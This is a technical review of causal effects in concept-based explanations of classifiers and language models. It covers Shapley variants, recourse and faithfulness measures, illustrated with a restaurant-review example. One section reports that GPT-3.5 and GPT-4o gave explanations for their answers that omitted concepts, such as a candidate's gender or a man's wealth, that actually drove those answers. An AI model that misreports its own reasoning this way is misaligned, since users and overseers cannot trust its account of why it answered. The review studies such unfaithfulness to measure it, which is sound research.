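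To test the result, they estimated interventional indirect effects, in which each concept's vector comes from a randomly chosen similar input. One task, flying an aircraft behind another, had four concepts, and exactly two were present at any time: either lead or lag pursuit, and either climbing or diving. The table gives the share of the effect that passed through concepts that were present. "Earlier network" is a concept bottleneck model for the birds and a similar design with single-number concepts for the other two tasks.

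| Task | CCW-Net | Earlier network | Earlier network's concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying an aircraft | 94.5% | 50.0% | 91% and 98% for the two pairs |
| Driving a simulated car | 89.8% | 33.1% | 90% |
| Identifying birds | 91.3% | 41.6% | 98% |

The earlier networks predicted the concepts correctly most of the time, but much of their output depended on concepts that they had correctly predicted to be absent. The shares for the aircraft and the car, 50% and 33%, are what we would expect if the effect were spread evenly over all the concepts. This is strong evidence that an accurate concept label can be a poor guide to what determines a prediction.

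Most of the improvement came from the network's design, not the three training conditions. Without those conditions, CCW-Net still had 88.1% on the aircraft task and 87.5% on the driving task, and Rountree and colleagues didn't use them for the birds. The result also depends on good labels. In a separate set of runs on the aircraft task, making 10% of the labels wrong reduced the share from 97.3% to 71.6%. Concept accuracy stayed at about 96%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the change.

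The shares for the aircraft and the car have a narrower meaning than they seem to. Rountree and colleagues calculate the share for lead pursuit from its vector's effect on the output when lead pursuit stays present and the aircraft goes from climbing to diving. If the vector changes the output, it must contain something that differs between climbing and diving. This may be legitimate, since a pilot may pursue another aircraft differently while climbing. But the share would be just as high if the vector duplicated the information about climbing. Each vector in the aircraft task has 16 numbers, which is ample space for the duplicate information.

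So the direct effect is zero for the vectors, but not necessarily for the concepts they are named after. In a review classifier of this design, the vector called "service" could contain information about the food. We could look for this by editing only the words about food and checking whether the service vector changes. CCW-Net also has no arrows between its concept vectors, so replacing the service vector leaves the food vector unchanged, even if the text about service helped to determine both.

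### Asking the model what it sees

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues start from an existing language model and build a graph of concepts from its own judgements. Their method has four phases:

1. The model classifies a set of texts, and its predictions replace the original labels.
2. It proposes concepts that distinguish between the predicted classes and judges which classes each concept supports in each text. A headache, for example, might support both migraine and sinusitis.
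3. It rewrites each text repeatedly, changing one concept at a time, to produce combinations of concepts that are rare in the original texts. These are the counterfactual chains.
4. A causal discovery algorithm looks for a graph that fits the judgements.

The graph must begin with the text and end with the prediction, and the text may affect the prediction only through the concepts. The concepts may affect one another in any direction, including in cycles.

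Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied the method to Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b on three tasks, one of which was LIBERTy's disease data. On the disease data, the concepts the models proposed matched the symptoms behind the texts, but the arrows between them differed from model to model. As a test, the researchers tried to predict each model's diagnosis from the concepts with arrows leading to it. Their predictions were correct in 63% to 67% of cases, compared with an average of 56% to 61% for other sets of concepts and 33% for guessing.

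The advantage is consistent across models and tasks, but it is weak evidence for the arrows. Many of the other sets contain only one or two concepts, so they are bound to predict less. More importantly, the test measures prediction, not the effect of an intervention. If the model's judgement about light sensitivity affects its judgement about headaches, each will help predict the other, so a reversed arrow could do equally well on the test.

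The test also casts some doubt on the rule that the text acts only through the concepts. If the rule held, we might expect the concepts to predict more than two thirds of the diagnoses. Part of the shortfall may be because the test used a simple statistical model that can't represent interactions between concepts.

Another difficulty is that the model makes its judgements in response to separate prompts, so its answer about whether a headache supports migraine may not match the representation it used for the diagnosis. It might diagnose migraine first and then label every symptom as supporting it. The symptoms would then be related because of the diagnosis, but the graph doesn't allow arrows out of the diagnosis, so the algorithm might draw arrows between the symptoms instead. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the model's own annotations can introduce errors, and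 suggest outside checks. Researchers with access to the activations could also test an arrow by swapping features, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California.

Cycles complicate the definitions of effects. Suppose a classifier's estimates of service and food influence each other:

```
service estimate = words about service + 0.2 × food estimate
food estimate    = words about food + 0.3 × service estimate
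```

If we overwrite the service estimate with a value one point higher, the food estimate rises by 0.30. If we improve the words about service by one point instead, the higher food estimate feeds back into the service estimate, which rises by 1 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.3) = 1.06 in total, and the food estimate rises by 0.32. The difference is small here, but with coefficients of 0.8 in both directions, the food estimate would rise by 0.8 if we overwrote the service estimate and by 2.2 if we improved the text. When we base an explanation on a graph with cycles, we therefore have to specify whether we are changing the text or the concept inside the model.

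## Shapley values that separate direct from indirect effects

So far, we have asked how the output changes when one concept changes. Many explanations instead divide a single prediction among the concepts. In the worked example, a review with good service and praise for the food scores 4.5 stars, while the average over all reviews is 0.5 × 2.1 + 0.5 × 4.1 = 3.1. That leaves 1.4 stars to divide between service and food.

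In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the rise in earnings when they join. The rise can depend on who has already joined, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order. To explain a prediction, we treat the concepts as the team, and a concept joins when we reveal its value.

Let v(R) be the average prediction when we have revealed only the concepts in R. Two concepts have two orders, so

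share of service = ½ × [v(service) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(food)]

and the formula for food swaps the two names. The shares always add up to v(both) − v(nothing), which is 1.4 here.

### Filling in the hidden concept

We know that v(nothing) is 3.1 and v(both) is 4.5. To calculate v(service), we have to decide what to assume about the food, which is still hidden.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for drawing hidden values without regard to the revealed ones. Across all reviews, 60% praise the food and half describe good service, so

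v(service) = 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 3.7

v(food) = 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 3.75

| Order | Service adds | Food adds |
|---|---|---|
| Service, then food | 3.7 − 3.1 = 0.60 | 4.5 − 3.7 = 0.80 |
| Food, then service | 4.5 − 3.75 = 0.75 | 3.75 − 3.1 = 0.65 |
| Average | 0.675 | 0.725 |

Food gets slightly more credit than service. This rule suits someone who wants to explain only the classifier, because anyone can feed it any combination of concepts. Some combinations may be impossible, though, such as lobster without seafood.

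*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) treats revealing a concept as an intervention and lets the hidden concepts change in response. If we make service good, 80% of diners praise the food, so v(service) rises to 4.1, the average prediction under good service. Making diners praise the food doesn't change the service, so v(food) is still 3.75.

| Order | Service adds | Food adds |
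|---|---|---|
| Service, then food | 4.1 − 3.1 = 1.00 | 4.5 − 4.1 = 0.40 |
| Food, then service | 4.5 − 3.75 = 0.75 | 3.75 − 3.1 = 0.65 |
| Average | 0.875 | 0.525 |

Now service ranks well above food, although the review and the classifier are the same. The reversal depends entirely on the arrow from service to food. If a capable manager were instead responsible for both, making service good wouldn't change the verdict on food, and this rule would give 0.675 and 0.725 again.

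A third rule draws the hidden values from reviews that share the revealed ones. Two thirds of the reviews that praise the food also describe good service, so v(food) becomes 4.0, and the shares are 0.75 for service and 0.65 for food. The share for food now includes credit for the good service that tends to accompany praise for the food. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) illustrates this problem with a model of salaries. Under this rule, revealing someone's education changes their expected age, even though changing their education would not change their age.

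### Direct and indirect credit

Heskes and colleagues also split each concept's contribution into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the prediction when we reveal the concept but keep the distribution of the hidden concepts fixed. The indirect part is the further change when we let that distribution change as a result.

If we reveal service first, the prediction rises from 3.1 to 3.7 while the share of diners who praise the food stays at 60%, and then to 4.1 when that share rises to 80%. The direct part of service's contribution is 0.6 and the indirect part is 0.4. If we reveal food first, food is already known and can't change when we reveal service, so service's contribution of 0.75 is all direct.

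direct share of service = (0.6 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.675

indirect share of service = (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

All of food's 0.525 is direct, because food doesn't affect service. Service's direct share equals the whole share it gets under Janzing and colleagues' rule, which leaves out indirect effects by design.

Heskes and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared a day in October with one in December, both at about 13 degrees Celsius. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. With independent draws, the explanations for the two days were almost the same and mainly credited the temperature. The causal version also credited the season, which distinguished a cool autumn day from a mild winter one. The researchers consider this explanation more sensible, but they did not test whether it helps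 people, leaving that to later user studies.

### Revealing causes first

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps only the orders in which causes come before their effects. For our review, that leaves the order in which we reveal service first, so service gets 1.0 and food gets only the 0.4 it adds once we know about the service.

This drops symmetry, one of the four conditions that define the Shapley value. Symmetry requires equal credit for two concepts that always contribute equally. Frye and colleagues argue that this is unreasonable when one concept completely determines another, since we may want to give all the credit to the cause.

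They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When they averaged over all orders of revealing the variables, sex had a fairly small share of the model's accuracy. When they revealed age, sex, race and native country before the other variables, sex had the largest share, about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. Those 3 points matter more than they may seem to, because always predicting the lower income would already be right 76% of the time.

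Frye and colleagues attribute the increase to sex predicting marital status, occupation and working hours. But they fill in hidden variables using data from people with the same revealed values, not by intervention. They therefore count every association between sex and the later variables as an effect of sex, including any that arises from how people were selected for the dataset.

### Crediting arrows

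*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of the variables. It compares an input with a reference input and updates the arrows one path at a time, averaging over the possible orders.

The diner whose praise depends on service writes a review that scores 1.5 stars after bad service and 4.5 after good service. If the direct arrow changes first, it adds 1.0 star, and the route through food then adds 2.0. In the reverse order, each change adds 1.5. Averaging over the two orders gives the direct arrow 1.25 stars and each of the two arrows on the route through food 1.75.

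For this comparison, the method averages the two ways of dividing the total effect into natural direct and indirect effects. Over all diners, it gives (1.2 + 1.4) / 2 = 1.3 stars direct and (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7 indirect. Whether we start from good or bad service makes no difference, because the method always splits the interaction equally. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) uses Shapley averaging in medicine for the same reason.

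Wang and colleagues tested their method on a nutrition survey of 9,932 people, using a linear model to predict survival and a causal graph they drew themselves. The method's average error was zero for both direct and indirect effects. Independent draws also had zero error for direct effects, but an error of 0.8 for indirect ones. The causes-first method had errors of 1.5 for direct effects and 0.6 for indirect ones. This confirms that Wang and colleagues' method works as intended, but linear models are the easy case because the order of updates doesn't matter.

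They also explained a nonlinear model's prediction for a 40-year-old, with a 35-year-old as the reference. Filling in hidden values from similar people made being older look protective, giving age a share of −0.26. The person's magnesium level suggested an age over 40, so revealing the actual age lowered the predicted risk. When hidden values were drawn independently, age had a share of 0.10.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that Shapley Flow gives no credit to what a mediator contributes independently of its causes. Wang and colleagues' experiments largely avoid this by giving every variable its own noise term, which can receive credit. Sun and colleagues' method also updates arrows, but an arrow into a variable must come before the arrows out of it. For our review, this allows three orders:

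| Order of arrows | Service → food | Service → stars | Food → stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service → food, service → stars, food → stars | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Service → food, food → stars, service → stars | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Service → stars, service → food, food → stars | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

In the first row, for example, the verdict on food responds to good service, but the text describes good service only half the time. The average prediction is (2.7 + 4.1) / 2 = 3.4, which is 0.3 above 3.1. Adding the values on the arrows that leave each concept gives 1.02 stars for service and 0.38 for food, close to the causes-first result.

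Sun and colleagues illustrate their method with two features. The first is a random number between 0 and 1, the second is the first plus another such number, and the output is the larger of the two features. When the features are 1 and 2, averaging over both orders of the features gives them shares of 3/4 and 5/4, while Sun and colleagues' method gives 3/2 and 1/2. But this calculation starts from an output of 0, although their definition calls for the average output, which is 1. With that correction, averaging gives 1/4 and 3/4, and their method gives 1/2 each. Their method still gives the first feature, which is the cause, more credit than averaging does, but the two features now tie instead of switching rank.

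### How the shares differ from natural effects

Heskes and colleagues' direct and indirect Shapley values for service, 0.675 and 0.2, are much smaller than the natural direct and indirect effects, 1.2 and 0.6. This is mainly because they are measured against an average review, and half of all reviews already describe good service. Revealing service first therefore adds 1.0 star, half the total effect of 2.0. If food is revealed first, it is already fixed when service is revealed, so service gets no indirect credit.

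The shares also depend on the review. For a review with bad service and no praise for the food, the same causal rule gives −0.75 to service and −0.85 to food, so food ranks first again. A ranking based on one review can't be taken as a general ranking of the concepts' effects.

The shares also don't describe the diner who wrote the review. Half of the reviews with good service and praise for the food come from diners who would have praised the food whatever the service. For these diners, service has no effect through food, but the method still gives service an indirect share of 0.2 because it draws the hidden verdict from the population. Drawing the verdict this way avoids assuming cross-world independence, but it creates a problem like the one Miles found with interventional effects.

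### Is it right to average over orders?

The main objection to averaging over all orders is that a cause has to share credit with its own effects. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) includes a chain in which X affects M and M affects the output. Setting either one raises the average output from 0.5 to 1, and each gets a causal Shapley value of 0.25. If M weren't listed as a concept, X would get the full 0.5. In the restaurant example, service gets 1.0 star when it is the only concept listed and 0.875 when we add food. Wang and colleagues make this objection to the causal version, and Sun and colleagues add that it makes little sense to set an effect to its observed value while its cause is still unknown.

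Heskes and colleagues reply that revealing causes first makes the shares unstable. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present and 0 otherwise, and each concept is independently present half the time. The average output is ½. For an input with exactly one concept present, revealing one concept leaves the average at ½, and revealing the other raises it to 1. Averaging over both orders gives each concept ¼. Adding a zero-strength causal arrow from the first concept to the second changes the causes-first shares to 0 and ½, even though the data and the classifier stay the same. Heskes and colleagues also cite a theory that people judge causes by considering several possible scenarios, but they accept that people may prefer to blame the root cause when events have a clear order in time.

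The instability is a good reason not to rely on causes-first shares when an arrow is doubtful or very weak, but it still leaves the use of the 0.875 unclear. The causes-first share of 1.0 is how far the average rating would rise if all service became good. The 0.875 is the average of that rise and the 0.75 that good service adds when every diner already praises the food. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more generally that dividing credit in a game doesn't match what people want from explanations. Two concepts give only four values (3.1, 4.1, 3.75 and 4.5), which are easy to report without averaging, but ten concepts would give 1,024, so some summary would be necessary.

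### Recent uses with concepts

Recent methods that apply Shapley values to concepts mostly ignore the causal effects of concepts on one another. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) treats the content words of a prompt as concepts and measures how much a language model's response changes when different sets of them are present. Toker and colleagues tested ConceptSHAP, which divides a model's predictive performance, rather than its output on a particular text, among concepts, so they could use it only to explain the model as a whole.

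Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, divide the effect of several "actionable concepts", which are treatments that affect a real outcome rather than properties of a classifier's input. Each treatment stays at its baseline until its turn to change. If we treated service and food this way, starting from a review with neither, service would get 1.25 stars and food 1.75. Shapley Flow produced the same two numbers for the diner whose praise depends on service, but there the 1.75 was part of the effect of service. In simulations with interacting treatments, Georgiades and Varnava's method had an average error of 0.107, against 0.173 for changing one treatment at a time. Without interactions, it had no advantage.

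The closest use of a causal order is in medicine. van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, predict relapse-free survival for 845 patients with colorectal cancer. They treat a large group of genes as a single feature, much as a concept can cover many words, and the disease stage as a mediator. They reveal the genes before the stage, so the genes get credit for their effect through the stage. They recommend this order because adding genes to a model that already includes the stage often improves its predictions very little, which can make the genes look irrelevant.

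*shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, can calculate both the causal and the causes-first versions for tables of data. The user supplies a partial causal order and, for the causal version, says which groups of variables have a hidden common cause. Using either version on a text classifier would also require texts for the different combinations of concepts, which a simulator like LIBERTy's could supply.

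## Which effect an explanation should report

In the worked example, better service has a total effect of 2.0 stars, a natural direct effect of 1.2, and controlled direct effects of 1.0 and 1.5. All four figures are correct, but anyone who reports only one has to choose among them. Some researchers argue for direct effects because they want to know how a model uses its input, while others argue for total effects because they want to advise people on what to do.

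### The argument for direct effects

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, study the explanations that language models write for their own answers. To check these explanations, they first have to decide which effects a good explanation would mention. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. An explanation should describe how the model reached its answer to one particular question.
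2. If a concept matters only because it changed another concept in the question, the other concept is what influenced the answer.
3. The explanation should therefore mention the concepts that had large direct effects on that answer.

Suppose a review complains about a rude waiter and a bland lobster. The waiter's rudeness may have made the lobster seem bland to the diner, but the classifier receives only the words and would give them the same score if the cook were to blame. We can therefore describe how the classifier reached its score without knowing why the diner disliked the lobster.

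The second premise is less convincing when the model infers one concept from another. In an example from Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5 has to choose between a 54-year-old and a 26-year-old for a nursing job. It writes that the older candidate "likely has more life and work experience", though the question never mentions experience. If we count experience as a concept in the model's reasoning, age has an indirect effect. But an explanation that mentioned experience and left out age would be worse, because the reader wouldn't learn that the model inferred experience from age.

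Janzing and colleagues make a similar argument about tabular data. They distinguish an object's true features from the inputs given to the algorithm. If a bank clerk types a different salary into a form, the customer's actual salary doesn't change, and neither does the number in the savings box. They say that to explain the algorithm's output, we need to know only that the inputs cause it, not how salary affects savings in the world.

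The simplest example has two yes-or-no inputs that always agree in the data, and an algorithm that copies the first and ignores the second. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above average. If we draw the hidden inputs from cases that match the known ones, the Shapley method gives each input half the credit, 0.25. If we draw them without regard to the known ones, the second input correctly gets no credit.

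This argument is harder to apply to text, because a review has no separate field for service. An editor has to change the words about service and leave the rest alone, which may not be possible for every pair of concepts. Matton and colleagues allow concepts to affect one another in the world, but explicitly assume that someone can change each one in the text while holding the others fixed.

### The argument for total effects

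Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, consider people who want to change a decision, such as an applicant whose loan a bank has refused. The bank's model will score the applicant's whole situation after they act, so useful advice has to take the consequences of the action into account.

In their example, the bank grants a loan if salary + 5 × savings reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has savings of $25,000, which gives $200,000. If savings stayed the same, the applicant would need a raise of $25,000, or 33%. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so we can compare the two effects of an extra dollar of salary:

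direct effect = 1.00

total effect = 1.00 + 0.30 × 5 = 2.50

A raise of $10,000, or about 13%, is therefore enough. The larger raise that was advised would also get the loan, but it is two and a half times as much as necessary.

Ignoring the consequences of a change can also produce advice that doesn't work. Karimi and colleagues describe rice farmers who consider moving a paddy uphill. The temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, which could cancel the benefit they expected. In the earlier restaurant example, an owner who improved service would have the same problem, because diners would become more demanding.

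Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man classified as risky, the best action when consequences were ignored was to wait six years. Their method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 to 22 months. For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, actions chosen without considering consequences required on average 39% more effort with one model and 65% more with another.

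These figures depend on a graph the researchers assumed and linear equations they fitted to the data. They had already proved that, if the causal model is right, the best advice under their method can't require more effort than advice that ignores consequences. The experiment suggests how much consequences can matter, but it doesn't test whether real borrowers would get better advice.

### What changes when the diners change

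The worked example shows what each side measures. In the table below, the first two changes affect only the diners, and the third affects only the classifier.

| Change to the example | Total effect | Natural direct effect | Controlled direct effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 and 1.5 |
| Good service stops improving the verdict on food | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 and 1.5 |
| 80% of diners praise the food even after bad service | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 and 1.5 |
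| The classifier ignores the words about service | 0.6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

In the second row, 40% of diners praise the food regardless of the service, so the average under good service falls from 4.1 to 3.3 stars. The total effect drops to 1.2, although the classifier has not changed. In the third row, even the natural direct effect changes, as it did when better service made diners more demanding.

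In the last row, a review scores 3.0 if it praises the food and 1.5 if it doesn't, whatever it says about service. Better service still raises the average score by 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 stars, because more diners then praise the food. A positive total effect is therefore not evidence that the classifier uses the concept.

These results favour controlled direct effects for describing the classifier. But for an owner deciding whether to train the waiters, the total effect should fall when waiters stop influencing opinions of the food, because training them would then gain fewer than 2.0 stars.

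Controlled direct effects change when diners word their reviews differently. Suppose that half of the reviews with good service and praise call the food "excellent" and score 5.0, while the other half call it "decent" and score 4.0, for an average of 4.5. If only 20% said "excellent", the average would be 4.2, and the controlled direct effect with praise would fall from 1.5 to 1.2. Only the score for a particular text depends on the classifier alone.

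### Comparing models' explanations with direct effects

Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, then edit the question to remove or replace one concept while keeping the others the same. The model under study answered each version 50 times. They measured a concept's effect by the KL divergence between the model's answer distributions before and after the edit, which is zero if the distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

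The nursing question shows how this works. GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old man over the 26-year-old woman in 26% of its answers. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. The effect of gender is then

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) = 0.42

GPT-3.5 never mentioned gender in its explanations.

These measure natural direct effects, as CEBaB's edits do. But the KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't give the direction of an effect, and direct and indirect effects measured this way may not add up to the total effect.

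The faithfulness score is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between the size of each concept's effect and how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. A score of 1 is perfect. A statistical model pools information across questions, because 50 answers and a handful of concepts give noisy estimates.

They tested three models from 2023 and 2024 on two tasks of 30 questions each. The social bias questions describe two people and ask which one fits some description, usually giving only weak evidence. The medical questions come from licensing exams and describe a patient. The table gives the average scores, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

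| Model | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence. All three scored about 0.95 on the five bias questions that had a clear answer, so the low scores aren't simply due to a flaw in the method.

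The results for single questions are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the model is asked who is generally incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answer, and their tasks had an effect of 0.03. Its explanations always mentioned the tasks and never the wealth.

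GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question but mentioned wealth in only 2% of its explanations. Wealth had an effect of 0.28, not far below the 0.37 for the tasks. A model can therefore score fairly high despite a serious omission in its explanations.

### Would the results change if other concepts could respond?

Counting indirect effects as well probably wouldn't change the findings about social bias, because GPT-4o's explanation would still be unfaithful in omitting a concept that directly influenced its answer. To calculate a total effect, someone would also have to decide how being poor changes what a man does at a bake sale, which comes close to writing the stereotype into the causal graph.

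The medical scores are more sensitive. One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed during cheerleading practice. She is "noted to be anorexic", calls herself fat, and refuses hospital meals. Every explanation from all three models mentioned her anorexia, but removing the statement about it had an effect of at most 0.04. Matton and colleagues suspect that the models could still infer anorexia from the rest of the question.

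If she didn't have an eating disorder, she would presumably eat the meals. An edit that also changed whether she eats them might well have a large effect, since the question asks about her long-term treatment. The published figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a rough idea of how much the score could change. The simple correlation across the question's nine concepts is −0.33, close to the pooled estimate of −0.27.

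| Assumed effect of anorexia, with the other effects unchanged | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.04, as measured | −0.33 |
| 0.32, equal to the largest measured effect | 0.02 |
| 1.00 | 0.26 |

The largest measured effect belongs to the patient's mental status, which Claude never mentioned, so its explanations would remain incomplete in any case.

A total effect isn't quite what we want here either, because the edit used to measure it changes only the consequences of anorexia. The patient's belief that she is fat may be a cause of the disorder, in which case the edit would leave it in place and the model could still infer anorexia from it. To find out how much the model relies on the idea of anorexia, we should remove every clue to it, whichever way the causal arrows run. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several correlated concepts together in future work. They also note that replacing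 a concept causes less trouble than removing it, because the model can use the new value instead of inferring a missing one.

Mayne and colleagues provide later evidence, but their study isn't a replication because it used a different measure. They tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour on similar cases. The explanations helped for every model they studied, raising prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

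In their results, larger models in the Qwen 3 family did better, while proprietary models showed no clear trend. This also counts against a general rule that more capable models explain themselves less faithfully, which one might infer from GPT-3.5's higher scores. The two studies are compatible, since an explanation can improve predictions and still omit an important influence.

### Unlikely combinations

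One objection to direct effects is that they can require unlikely combinations of concepts. A classifier may have seen few texts with such combinations in training, so its scores for them may be poor evidence of how it normally behaves. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues edit whole texts, rather than lists of concept values, partly to avoid combinations that no natural text could express.

How much this matters depends on the combination. Good service without praise for the food makes up 10% of reviews in the worked example, so it isn't unusual. Lobster without seafood is impossible, so it has no effect to report. When a combination is rare but possible, a developer may still want to know how the classifier responds, since a user could submit such a text, but it shouldn't have much weight in an average that describes ordinary use. Reporting each controlled direct effect separately, along with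 how common the combination is, largely solves this problem.

Total effects can also involve unusual combinations. In the story of the capable manager, making every waiter polite would raise the share of reviews with good service but no praise for the food from 10% to 40%.

Advice has to describe changes a person can make, as well as a realistic combination of features. Karimi and colleagues point out that a customer with a higher credit score and otherwise the same details may well exist, but an applicant can't change a credit score directly. The applicant has to change something else that affects the score, such as salary or savings.

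### Concepts that work only through others

A second objection is that an explanation based on direct effects omits any concept that affects the classification only through other concepts. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, give examples from classifiers of celebrity photographs. They calculate the probability that changing a concept would change the classification, first with the other concepts responding according to a causal graph and then with the concepts treated as independent.

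| Change | Others respond | Others stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding makeup, for young women without it whom the classifier considered unattractive | 0.410 | 0.353 |
| Making one young-looking person old | 0.121 | 0 |
| Making people old, averaged over young people whom the classifier considered young | 0.972 | 0.966 |

In the second row, the classifier still considered the person young after the image generator aged the face. It changed its answer only if the person also had gray hair or glasses, so age affected the answer entirely through those concepts. The last row suggests that this is unusual, since holding hair and glasses fixed makes almost no difference on average. The comparison also depends on the graph, which the researchers built from patterns in the data and a language model's judgement about the direction of the arrows.

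A direct effect of zero correctly describes how the classifier responded to that person's face, but it misleads readers if they conclude that age made no difference. The same is true of gender in Toker and colleagues' simulated job applications.

One remedy is to also report the direct effects of the mediators. In the loan example, a reader who knows that the model gives each dollar of salary a weight of 1 and each dollar of savings a weight of 5 can work out the total effect for any savings rate. For someone who saves 10% of their salary, the total effect is 1.00 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.50 per extra dollar of salary, instead of 2.50.

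In the restaurant example, interaction means that the separate effects are not enough to calculate a total effect. If there are no confounders, anyone can calculate one by combining the four average star values with their own estimate of how service changes diners' opinions. The star values can't be recovered from the total effect, because many different classifiers would give a total effect of 2.0. This is a strong reason to publish the star values even when the main interest is in the total effect.

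### Matching the effect to the question

Most of the disagreement disappears once we specify the question.

| Question | Effect | Answer in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| How does the classifier respond to what a review says about service? | Controlled direct effects | 1.0 star without praise for the food, 1.5 with it |
| How much would predicted ratings rise if service improved? | Total effect | 2.0 stars |
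| How much would they rise if diners kept the opinions of the food that they have after bad service? | Natural direct effect | 1.2 stars |
| Does the score depend on a forbidden route? | Path-specific effect along that route | Depends on which route is forbidden |

Janzing and colleagues address the first question, as do Matton and colleagues for language models. Karimi and colleagues address the second. They object when people treat a model's direct effects as advice, but they don't deny that the model has such effects.

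For the last question, editing one concept is enough if the forbidden route is the direct one. Swapping the two men's wealth in the bake sale question is a good test because their tasks stay the same and wealth shouldn't affect the answer. But if the forbidden route runs through another concept, such as an applicant's name, an edit that holds the name fixed will miss it. The total effect can also miss it if a permitted route has the opposite effect.

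The choice is harder when one explanation has to serve several purposes. If a bank tells a customer that it refused a loan because of a low salary, the customer will want to know both how the model used the salary and how large a raise would help. In the loan example, the answers are $1.00 per dollar and $10,000, and the bank can't derive the second from the first without knowing how much of a raise the customer would save. The bank should either give both answers or make clear that the explanation isn't advice.

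### What to state alongside the number

An explanation such as "Service: 1.2 stars" should also state the causal graph, the kind of effect, the values compared, the concepts held fixed, and the population, because readers need these to interpret the result.

The total effect depends on the graph. For the same reviews, it was 2.0 stars in the original story and 1.3 in the manager's. Bjøru and colleagues drew no arrow between youth and gender, although the two are related in their data, because they attributed the relationship to how the photographs were selected. Readers can dispute this assumption only if the explanation states it. Even if readers accept the graph, it may not determine a single number. For makeup, the graph and data allow any probability from 0.401 to 0.442, so the explanation should report the range too.

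The values compared also matter. Improving and worsening the service have natural direct effects of different sizes, and in Matton and colleagues' bake sale question, removing the men's wealth and swapping it reveal different behavior. When the question didn't mention wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help, whereas they almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Swapping the men's wealth revealed a bias, because the models chose the man asking for help more often when he was rich.

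The explanation should also give the values of the concepts held fixed, and say whether the editor kept the tone of the review.

The size of an effect can depend heavily on the population. Bjøru and colleagues found that adding gray hair would change the classification to old for 32% of the people classified as young. The figure was 58% for men and 18% for women.

A complete statement for the worked example could read: "For diners who had bad service, good service would have raised the predicted rating by 1.2 stars on average if each diner's verdict on the food had stayed the same. We assume that service can influence this verdict, and that service, the verdict and the rating have no common causes."
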